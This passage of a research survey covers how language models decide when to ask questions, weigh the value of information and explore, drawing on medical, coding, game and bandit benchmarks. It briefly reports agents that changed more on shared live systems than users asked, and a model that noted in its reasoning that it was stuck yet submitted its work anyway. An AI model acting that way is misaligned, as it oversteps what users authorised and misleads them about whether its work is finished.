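| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0% | 69.8% | 3.2 | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 | 23.3% |

Accuracy alone would hide much of the difference between these models, because every answer is either true or false and a model that lacks information can still be right half the time by guessing. If Gemini 3 Flash had answered correctly whenever it had enough information and guessed at random otherwise, it would have scored about 70%, close to its actual 67.5%.

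Huang and colleagues conclude that models often stop before they have enough information. This is true of the models lower in the table, but those at the top usually asked more questions than they needed. GPT-5 stopped exactly when it had enough information in only 14% of games. The test does not penalise unnecessary questions, but they would usually be a disadvantage elsewhere.

Whether a model stops early also depends on the domain. In the gene problems with four missing values, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about four questions and collected enough information in around 90% of games, the best result of any model, although it had ranked near the bottom in the logic games and took part in fewer of the experiments. GPT-5 asked about three questions and collected enough information in 63% of games when it had to identify the network's final state, and in 52% when it had to predict a single gene. Gemini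 3 Flash asked 1.2 questions on average in the final-state task and collected enough information in 11% of games.

The early stops are more surprising because the instructions told the model that the initial facts were insufficient and that it had to ask questions first. Smaller models relied on this reminder. Without it, the share of logic games in which Qwen3-4B collected enough information fell by 14 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini's share hardly changed.

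In another experiment, the program rejected any answer that came before the third question in logic games with three missing values. The model could still choose its questions and stop after three. With this rule, Qwen3-30B had enough information in 53.2% of games, up from 27.5%. It also asked more questions than the rule required, perhaps because the rejection implied that something was still missing. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which already tended to ask enough, gained little. Qwen3-30B could often find the missing facts when it had to continue, so part of its problem was stopping too soon. However, the rule reveals roughly how many values are missing, which a real user wouldn't know.

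### Wrong first questions

A poor first question did surprisingly little harm when the second question was a good one. Huang and colleagues compared logic games in which the first question asked for one of the missing values with games in which the second question did but the first did not. The share of games that ended with enough information differed between the two groups by at most five percentage points for 12 of 14 models, and by at most ten for all 14. The comparison leaves out games in which neither of the first two questions asked for a missing value, so it shows that models can recover from one wasted question, but not that they usually do.

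Persistence mattered more when more values were missing. With one missing value, models that asked better questions in the first three turns tended to collect enough information more often (a correlation of 0.60). With three missing values, this correlation disappeared (−0.05), while the correlation between the number of turns and how often models collected enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. These figures are rough because they come from only 14 models.

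The models' written reasoning may help indicate which of them will recover from a wrong first question. If a model mentioned the right variables while planning its first question, it was more likely to ask for one of them next, even when its first choice was wrong. General remarks about needing more information did not predict this. This is consistent with QuestBench, where recognising that information was missing was only weakly linked to identifying what was missing.

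### Asking in the right order

The order of the questions doesn't affect the answer in the logic problems, but in medicine one finding often decides which test makes sense next. The decision tree for pelvic pain, for example, first separates acute from chronic pain, and the next examination depends on which it is. The medical problems in MT-InfoSeek hide the last one to four findings on a path through such a tree. The model receives a list of possible questions, some of them irrelevant, and a list of possible recommendations.

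GPT-5-mini's results with three hidden findings and ten irrelevant sets of questions look like this:

| What the model asked | Games | Right recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All three findings, in the right order | 61 | 82.0% |
| All three findings, in another order | 60 | 61.7% |
| Only some findings, in the right order | 210 | 52.9% |
| Only some findings, in another order | 31 | 25.8% |

The first two rows differ by 20 points, though in both cases the model had learned everything it needed. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy. But the order may only be a sign of what the model knows, because a model that knows the right procedure for a case will tend both to ask in the right order and to make the right recommendation.

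One of their own experiments supports this reading. When they gave the models all 59 decision trees word for word, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 55.7% to 88.4%, and the gap between the two orders shrank to less than five points (97.9% against 93.3%), though only 15 games were left in the second group. Knowing the procedure seems to have mattered more than the order.

Incomplete questioning was the more common failure. Without the trees, GPT-5-mini missed at least one finding in two-thirds of these games, and with them it still missed at least one in about 30%. Some of the misses may be due to errors by the language model that answered its questions by matching them to the patient's record. In a manual check of 200 of those answers, 7% were clearly wrong.

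### Having the answers and still getting it wrong

Twenty Questions has no fixed list of variables, so *k* has no definite value and the researchers could not score sufficiency. They reported success rates for two collections of items from Hu and colleagues' earlier work, with two models answering the questions.

| Asker | Common items, GPT-5-mini answers | Common items, Qwen3-30B answers | Things, GPT-5-mini answers | Things, Qwen3-30B answers |
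|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.3% | 39.6% | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 27.0% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17.1% | 20.7% | 11.0% | 14.5% |

For comparison, GPT-4 won 48.6% of the games on common items in Hu and colleagues' test without a list. The rules weren't identical, but GPT-5's advantage on common items looks small for a much stronger model, and it disappears with the other answerer. With 111 common items, though, a gap of about ten points could be due to chance.

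Wrong answers to the askers' questions don't explain why the askers lost. Huang and colleagues checked 1,669 of GPT-5-mini's answers to questions on which two stronger models agreed, and 99.9% were correct. The askers lost 72% of the games in this check. Uninformative questions were only part of the cause. When the items were common and Qwen3-30B answered, GPT-5-mini's questions were expected to remove more of the remaining uncertainty than Gemini 3 Flash's (22% against 17% on average), but Gemini won more games.

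To test how well models draw conclusions separately from how well they ask questions, the researchers gave several models the same finished dialogue and asked each to name the item. Stronger models were right more often. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when they let a second model play only the last turn. In one of the lost games, the model had good evidence that the item was a kind of bear, but it returned to candidates that didn't fit and guessed one of them.

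AR-Bench makes the same separation with harder puzzles. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave models 25 rounds to question five murder suspects, explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions, or guess a four-digit number. Given the same transcripts, larger models again drew better conclusions than smaller ones, at least for the stories and the numbers.

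In the murder cases, GPT-4o tended to ask vague questions such as "Did you notice anything unusual?", and after 25 rounds it had uncovered about half of what it needed to know. The average score for uncovering key facts rose by 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. Some slowing is normal, because a good detective asks the most useful questions first, but the models still had much left to uncover.

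The number game is the purest test of the three because a program gives feedback that is always correct. The secret number has four different digits, which allows 5,040 possibilities. After each guess, the player learns how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. A perfect player never needs more than seven guesses. GPT-4o had 25 and found the number in 35% of games. In 61% of its failures it misread the feedback, and in 55% it found a correct digit but didn't work out its position. When Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 100 guesses instead of 25, its success rate rose only from 8% to 18%.

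## Choosing between a question and an action

In most of the tests so far, an extra question used up at most one turn. Outside a game, a question takes up somebody's time, and a medical test can also cost money or hurt. The agent has to decide whether to ask or to act on what it already believes. Expected information gain (EIG) can't settle this, because it measures information in bits, regardless of how the agent will use it.

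The value of information puts a question and an action on the same scale. Let V be the average reward that an agent can expect from its best available action, given its current belief. Then

value of asking = (average of V over the possible answers) − (V now) − (cost of asking)

Suppose a user tells an agent to book "the usual train". Past bookings suggest a 90% chance that this means the 8:00 and a 10% chance that it means the 9:00. The right booking is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong one nothing. Booking the 8:00 without asking is worth 9 points on average, and asking first guarantees 10, so the user's answer adds 1 point. If the interruption takes away 2 points, the agent should book without asking. But if the user is travelling to a job interview and the right train is worth 100 points, the answer adds 10 and the agent should ask, even though it is as sure about the train as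 before.

A rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would treat both cases alike. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to confidence thresholds, which also need tuning for every task. They had agents calculate the value of each question in Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the largest gains where the penalty for asking was large.

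A question can also be informative but useless, if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. If the 8:00 train is sold out, asking which train the user meant reveals as much as before, but the agent will book the 9:00 either way. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also considers permission. An agent may learn little about the world by asking "Shall I pay now?", but the question may still be worth asking because the agent isn't allowed to pay without the user's approval.

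An agent can also learn what the user wants by acting. If the user can cancel the ticket for free, the agent can book the 8:00 and wait for a correction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore calculates a value of information for actions as well as questions, by estimating how well the agent would do on a second attempt after the user's correction.

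In theory, when asking carries no penalty, an answer can't make an agent's decisions worse, since the agent can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. But in MediQ, the medical test from the previous section, the option to ask questions made models less accurate.

### Ask or shoot

Collaborative Battleship, the game described earlier, forces this choice on every turn, since the Captain can either question the Spotter or fire at a square. Grand and colleagues give their Captains a rule that looks one step ahead. It takes the candidate question with the highest EIG and compares the chance of a hit now with the chance of a hit after the answer:

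ask if γ × (average of the best hit probability after each answer) > (best hit probability now)

The discount γ is 0.95, which slightly favours shooting now. In both of the invented situations below, the Captain thinks the answers yes and no are equally likely.

| Situation | Square | Hit probability now | After yes | After no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game | A | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Early in the game | B | 30% | 10% | 50% |
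| Just after a hit next to A | A | 85% | 95% | 75% |
| Just after a hit next to A | B | 40% | 20% | 60% |

Early in the game, the Captain would fire at A after a yes and at B after a no. The average chance of a hit is then (60% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 55%, which the discount reduces to about 52%. This is higher than the 40% chance without the question, so the Captain should ask. Just after the hit, A is the better target whatever the answer. The average chance is (95% + 75%) ÷ 2 = 85%, the same as without the question, and the discount lowers it to 81%, so the Captain should shoot. Both questions split the belief evenly and have the same EIG, but only the early one can change where the Captain fires next.

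The Captain has to pick the best square for each answer first, and then average those squares' probabilities. A fixed square's probability, averaged over the answers, equals its present probability (for A, 60% and 20% average to 40%), so a rule that averaged first would never ask a question. The formula in Grand and colleagues' paper seems to average first, but Captains that used the rule asked nearly all the questions they were allowed, so the program presumably picked the best squares first.

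The rule counts only the benefit to the next shot, so it undervalues a question that would help with several later shots. Exact planning over many steps quickly requires too much computation.

### What an unreliable answer can be worth

The Captain also has to allow for mistakes by the Spotter. An earlier section gave the EIG of a question when the answer is wrong with probability ε. To see where the formula comes from, let *p* be the probability that the true answer is yes. The Captain can hear "yes" because the true answer is yes and the Spotter gets it right, or because the true answer is no and the Spotter gets it wrong:

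P(hears yes) = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x, the Captain's uncertainty about what the Spotter will say is H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p). Some of this has nothing to do with the ships. Even a Captain who knew where every ship lay couldn't predict the Spotter's slips, and would still face an uncertainty of H(ε). Only the remainder is information about the board:

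EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

BED-LLM, the question-choosing method described earlier, makes the same kind of subtraction. The entropy of a yes-or-no event is never more than 1 bit, and here it reaches 1 bit when *p* is one half. No yes-or-no question can therefore yield more than 1 − H(ε). For ε = 0.1,

H(0.1) = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469

which leaves at most 0.531 bits. The limit is 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5% and 0.28 at 20%. At 50% it is zero, because the answer is then no better than a coin toss.

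### Who plays well, and why

CaptainQA, the part of the study that tests models as Captains, compares their play with 126 human games on 18 boards. A Captain had 15 questions and 40 shots. Players earned a 20-cent bonus for each hit and lost 10 cents for each miss, while questions were free. The models had the same limits and played each board three times, 54 games in all, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

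Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 first played unaided. Grand and colleagues then added up to three aids, which rely on a program that tracks the boards that could still be the real one. The program keeps only a weighted sample of these boards, because there are about a billion possible boards, too many to run every question against. After each answer, it updates the weights, allowing for errors as described earlier.

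- **Questions:** the model proposes up to ten questions, and the program asks the one with the highest EIG.
- **Shots:** the program fires at the square most likely to hide a ship.
- **Timing:** the program uses the one-step rule to decide whether to ask or shoot.

The main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

| Captain | Unaided | Questions | Shots | Questions and shots | All three |
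|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 | not tested |

Firing at random scores 0.317. A program that never asks questions and always fires at the most likely square scores 0.614, much better than either weaker model unaided. People scored 0.615, so on average their questions only made up for what they lost by choosing squares less precisely than the program.

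Better questions alone barely helped the weaker models. The question aid raised the average EIG of Llama's questions from 0.24 to 0.47 bits and almost eliminated the 18.5% that had an EIG of zero, but Llama's score rose by only 0.026. The shot aid raised the score by 0.318 with Llama's own questions, so the answers had been useful but Llama hadn't turned them into good shots. Once a program used the answers to choose shots, better questions raised the score by another 0.056.

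With all three aids, Llama 4 Scout beat unaided GPT-5 in 67% of matched games and people in 82%, up from 0% and 8% without them. Grand and colleagues matched games that Captains had played separately on the same board, and the Captain who sank all the ships in fewer shots won. The aided Llama's 54 games cost $1.44 to run, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5. But Llama only suggested questions. A program chose among them, picked the shots and decided whether to ask or shoot, so the result is stronger evidence about the program than about Llama's judgement.

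The number of questions is harder to interpret.

| Captain | Questions per game | Average EIG (limit 0.531) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, unaided | 8.0 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 14.1 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout, unaided | 14.9 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, all three aids | 15.0 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Scout, all three aids | 15.0 | 0.49 |

Grand and colleagues point out that stronger players asked fewer questions and saved some for later, while weaker models tended to use theirs up at the start. However, asking fewer questions was not a reliable sign of skill. Questions carried no penalty, and the best Captains used nearly all of theirs. Human pairs who asked more also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68).

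GPT-5 may have asked too few questions. When a program chose both the questions and the shots, GPT-5 asked about seven questions and scored 0.722, while Llama asked about fourteen and scored 0.741. The difference in scores is small for 54 games. Running GPT-5 with the timing aid would have tested this directly, but it would have cost too much.

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of the board game *Guess Who?*, in which the player has eight questions and then one guess to identify one of 100 described characters. Each condition had 60 games.

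| Player | Unaided | Question aid | Guess aid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 90.0% |

In the replication, better questions helped on their own, and they helped GPT-4o more than the guess aid did. These results support both aids but not the timing rule, because when questions carry no penalty and the player gets only one guess, the player should always ask all eight questions before guessing.

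### Paying for medical tests

Unlike Battleship, the medical benchmark in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) charges for questions. The benchmark, developed at Microsoft, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnostician, a doctor or a model, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file replies. Each round of questions counts as a $300 doctor's visit, and tests cost what a large US health system charged for them in 2023.

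Diagnosticians often ordered tests that the original doctors had never done. At first the answering model said such results were unavailable, but this hinted that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. The researchers then had the model invent plausible results that fitted the case. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies, real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

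| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cost limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no cost limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a harness in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. The first ranks the likely diseases, and the second picks tests that would tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work. When there is a cost limit, the panel sees estimated prices and can cancel an order.

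In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in hospital, and asked. The patient admitted drinking the sanitiser, a targeted test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

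Nori and colleagues write that plain o3 "seemed to lack a theory of information value", because it ordered tests that were reasonable but not the most informative for their price. The comparison is a little unfair to o3, since its prompt never mentioned cost and told it to make sure it asked enough questions and ordered enough tests. The results show that a model can spend far less without losing accuracy when its instructions make it weigh costs, but they leave open whether plain o3 could have done the same if told to.

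The doctors were also at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists. They could not use search engines, which might have led them to the published cases. They worked on only the 56 newest cases, while the models' figures cover all 304.

Every patient in the benchmark has a disease that was hard to diagnose, so it has no cases where the right decision is to stop testing because the patient is probably fine, as it often is in ordinary practice. The benchmark also scores accuracy and cost separately. The several-panel version diagnoses 5.6 percentage points more cases correctly than the version with a cost limit and spends $4,788 more per case, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the diagnosis would change for the patient, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

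Later work has moved towards ordinary hospital records. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) studies when a diagnostic agent should stop, using 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain. If the agent orders a test that the hospital never did, it is charged for it and told that no result was recorded. This avoids invented findings, but the agent can learn only what the original doctors chose to find out, so the records can't show how a different choice of tests would have turned out.

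*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (November 2026) does something similar with real emergency chest-pain cases, and charges for evidence. The best of ten open-weight models was right in only about half the cases, and every model missed at least a quarter of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment. Doctors took part too, but they read machine-translated records and each worked on different cases, so their scores are only a rough comparison.

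These ten models don't include the strongest ones, but *KlinikeBench* (September 2026) tests several of those on interactive diagnosis. By its strict measure of success, Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28.8% and GPT-6 Astra 24.3%. The measure appears to demand more than the right diagnosis, since a smaller model that the researchers trained diagnosed 44% of cases correctly but passed only 10%. The costs the paper reports are for running the models, so it can't show whether they order medical tests sensibly.

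### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

A coding agent can usually look in the code instead of asking or guessing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports, removing details such as error messages. A simulated user had the full report and could answer questions about it.

When the instructions required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These results measure how well the agents used the answers. To test whether the agents knew when to ask, the researchers made questions optional and mixed full reports with shortened ones, so a good agent would ask only about the shortened ones.

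| Agent | Neutral prompt: didn't ask when it should | Neutral prompt: asked needlessly | Strong encouragement: didn't ask when it should | Strong encouragement: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

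When encouraged more strongly to ask questions, Llama asked about almost every report, whether or not anything was missing, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling incomplete reports from complete ones without asking more needless questions.

The best questions were about things that the code couldn't reveal. In the compulsory condition, the two Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, some of which it could have answered itself, and searched for files even after the user had told it where they were. In testing when agents ask, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read for longer and then asked a good question would wrongly count as having failed to notice the missing information.

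Many gaps appear only once work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these gaps. It plants three to five in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the written task.

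In the next table, success means at least one of three attempts passed, and "gaps found" is the share of gaps the agent asked about.

| Agent | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Database, gaps found | Code, full information | Code, must ask | Code, gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
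| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The agents failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of its failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

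The drop in success makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was, because a task counts as passed only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 14% of attempts.

To discourage agents from asking about everything, the benchmark also reports Ask-F1, which combines the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking fifty questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. Ask-F1 weights all gaps equally and all questions equally. The benchmark includes only gaps that an agent could neither guess nor look up, so it never rewards going ahead on a sensible assumption.

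Newer models do much better. Scale Labs, whose parent company built the benchmark, lists scores of 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. In the original paper, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results, an Ask-F1 of 57.5% and a success rate of 39.3%, both on the database tasks.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) comes closer to measuring the value of information. Its agents help someone with a planning problem that a program can solve exactly, so the program can calculate how much worse the plan could be if a particular fact stayed unknown. Control versions of the tasks contain missing facts that don't affect the plan, which a good agent should not ask about. This method works only where a program can find the best plan. For ordinary programming, *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change what the finished software does.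 The coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands scored only about 10% on a measure that, like Ask-F1, combines coverage and relevance, while the paper's own method scored 20%.

If agents weighed the value of information, they would ask more questions when a mistake could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this by giving agents vague instructions for running live software, and the amount of possible damage barely affected their behavior. On systems that many services share, they changed more than the user had asked for in 60–77% of cases.

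How often a model asks questions can also depend partly on its harness, the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user something in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, where it tended to stop with a trial run and no question.

Models can fail even when they get the information they need. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals the requirements over a long session and criticises the work in progress, which roughly halves the success rates of the strongest models. These models find out most of what the user wants, but they also introduce bugs, forget requirements and break things that worked before, much as the models tested by Laban and colleagues got lost when instructions arrived in pieces.

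### How often deployed agents ask

All of these tests use simulated users and gaps that researchers created. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In about 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company, the study found that on the most complex tasks Claude asked a clarifying question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is everything Claude does between starting work and stopping.

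Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks probably involve more steps per turn. An agent with the same small chance of asking at each step would ask more often in a longer turn, however well it judged its uncertainty.

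Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping. The most common were to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%). Others were to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to ask for passwords or access (12%), and to get approval (11%). A test like HiL-Bench would miss the value of some of these stops, since approval matters even when the agent already knows what the user wants.

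The data contain little evidence about questions that Claude should have asked but didn't. The closest evidence comes from users' interruptions, 32% of which supplied missing technical context or corrections. A well-timed question might have prevented some of these, but others corrected ordinary mistakes. Anthropic can't judge from usage records whether a question was worth asking, because the records don't show what Claude would have done without the answer.

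Some of an agent's questions may be mostly about whether to stop. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines logs from one long effort to speed up a piece of software, much of it with Claude Code. The agent asked its user 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. The large improvements came after the human asked a question that sent the agent to a different part of the system or challenged a limit it had claimed. None came after the human supplied missing information, and the agent could already have made every measurement that the human's questions led to.

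## Exploring by trial and error

Often an agent has nobody to ask. A news site, for example, can only find out which of five headlines attracts the most readers by trying them, and it loses some readers each time it shows a weak one. The site has to balance exploration (acting to learn more) against exploitation (choosing whatever already looks best).

### Bandits and regret

The standard test of this balance is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. In each of T rounds, an agent chooses one of K options and sees only the result of that choice. Each option gives a reward with its own fixed probability, which the agent doesn't know. Every choice counts towards the score, unlike in the button game of Guiomar and colleagues, where presses earned nothing and players could concentrate on learning.

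Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If μ is an option's average reward and μ* is that of the best one,

regret = T · μ* − (the sum of μ over the options chosen)

Suppose one option gives 1 point with probability 0.6 and four others give 1 point with probability 0.4. An agent that settles on a wrong option for 100 rounds can expect 40 points instead of 60, so its regret is 20. Choosing at random would give a regret of only 16, because a fifth of the choices would be the best option.

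The greedy rule tries every option once and then always chooses the one with the highest average so far. On this problem, it permanently abandons the best option in at least a third of runs. The best option pays nothing on its first try with probability 0.4, and in 87% of those cases at least one other option pays. The best option's average is then 0, while any option that has paid once keeps an average above 0 however badly it does later, so the rule never returns to the best one. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,000 simulated runs of the rule, each lasting 100 rounds. In 48% of them, the rule never chose the best option in the last 50 rounds.

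The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for options that the agent has rarely tried, and chooses the option with the highest total:

total = average reward so far + √(C ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and C sets the size of the bonus. In theory C should grow with the logarithm of T, but C = 1 often works well. Suppose option A has succeeded 12 times in 24 tries and option B once in 4. With C = 1, A's total is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 and B's is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, so the agent tries B even though A has the higher success rate. If B fails, its total drops to 0.65 and the agent returns to A.

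Thompson sampling explores by chance instead of adding a bonus. The agent keeps a belief about each option's payoff probability, draws one random value from each belief, and chooses the option with the highest value. If every payoff probability is equally likely at first, B's value would be higher than A's about 21% of the time. This happens less often as evidence against B builds up.

Both rules keep returning to neglected options, but less and less often. On a problem like this one, their regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The greedy rule's average regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because some runs never recover.

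### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave this five-option problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, all from 2023. In each round, the prompt contained a description of the problem and the results so far. The researchers varied five features of the prompt, which gives 32 designs:

- The options were buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The description was neutral or mentioned the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
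- The history was a full list of results, or a summary with the number of tries and the average reward for each option.
- The model named one option, or gave a probability for each and let a program draw one.
- The model answered at once or reasoned first.

The most basic prompt combined buttons, a neutral description and the full list with a request to choose one option without reasoning. In more than 60% of the 20 runs, each 500 rounds long, GPT-4 chose the best option only a few times early on and then never again, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. In most of the other runs, it settled on the best option almost immediately.

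This problem was hard to see from the rewards in shorter runs. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than either UCB or Thompson sampling, even though half of its ten runs never chose the best option in the last 50 rounds. The lucky runs used almost no rounds to explore, and 100 rounds is too few for the full losses of the unlucky runs to become clear. The researchers therefore counted suffix failures instead of relying on rewards.

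Some prompts led to the opposite failure. When GPT-4 had to give probabilities, it avoided suffix failures but kept choosing all five options about equally often, long after the results began to favour one.

Only one configuration avoided both problems. In it, GPT-4 chose between buttons, with a hint about exploration, a summary of the history and an extra reminder to reason before answering. It had suffix failures in 3% of 40 runs of 200 rounds, about the same as UCB (2%). When it saw the full history instead of a summary, the rate was 12%. The researchers could afford to test GPT-4 on only about ten configurations in the main experiment, so the results don't show that it failed with all 31 other designs.

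GPT-4 did well with most prompts on an easier problem, where the best of four options paid off 75% of the time and the others 25%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also discuss parallel work by Park and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded on the harder problem with a different prompt that reweighted past results mathematically, but failed without the reweighting. So in both studies, success on the harder problem depended on a program that prepared the history for the model. A program can easily do this for five buttons, but averages are of little use when there are thousands of options and the agent has tried most of them once or never.

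### Varied words and varied actions

People usually make a model's output more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each next word. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *DORA Explorer* that this varies the words, while exploration requires different actions. Two long replies may be worded quite differently and still choose to open the same door. "Open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" are different actions, though only one word changes.

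Their method, DORA, needs no training. Before each action, it works as follows:

1. The model decides whether to explore. If not, it takes its most likely action.
2. If it explores, it writes a list of 20 possible actions in one go. Asking for one action 20 times would mostly return the same one.
3. A program deletes the actions that the agent has already tried in the same situation.
4. It scores each remaining action by how probable the model finds its words, with a penalty if some words are much less probable than others. This filters out garbled actions.
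5. It draws an action at random, with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, all actions are equally likely. The higher λ is, the more the draw favours the best-scoring action.

The model sets λ at each step in text games, but in the bandit test λ rises on a fixed schedule, so the agent explores early and exploits late. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, after 500 rounds of the same five-option problem.

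| Method | Regret | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Llama, temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 37.2 | 0% |
| Greedy rule | 48.5 | 47% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |

Choosing at random would give a regret of 80, so Llama did worse than chance at ordinary temperatures. The result at temperature 0 is exactly what an agent would get if it picked one option at the start of each run, kept it for all 500 rounds, and happened to pick the best option in two of the 20 runs.

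DORA's lead over a temperature of 1.5 is small for a test with 20 runs, and the schedule set when the model explored. The text games are a better test of the method because high temperatures fail there. In TextWorld, where the agent finds ingredients and follows recipes, Llama scored 39% at temperature 0, 0% at 1.5 and 45% with DORA. With DORA, it repeated actions it had already tried in the same situation 185 times, compared with more than 600 times with each of five other prompting methods.

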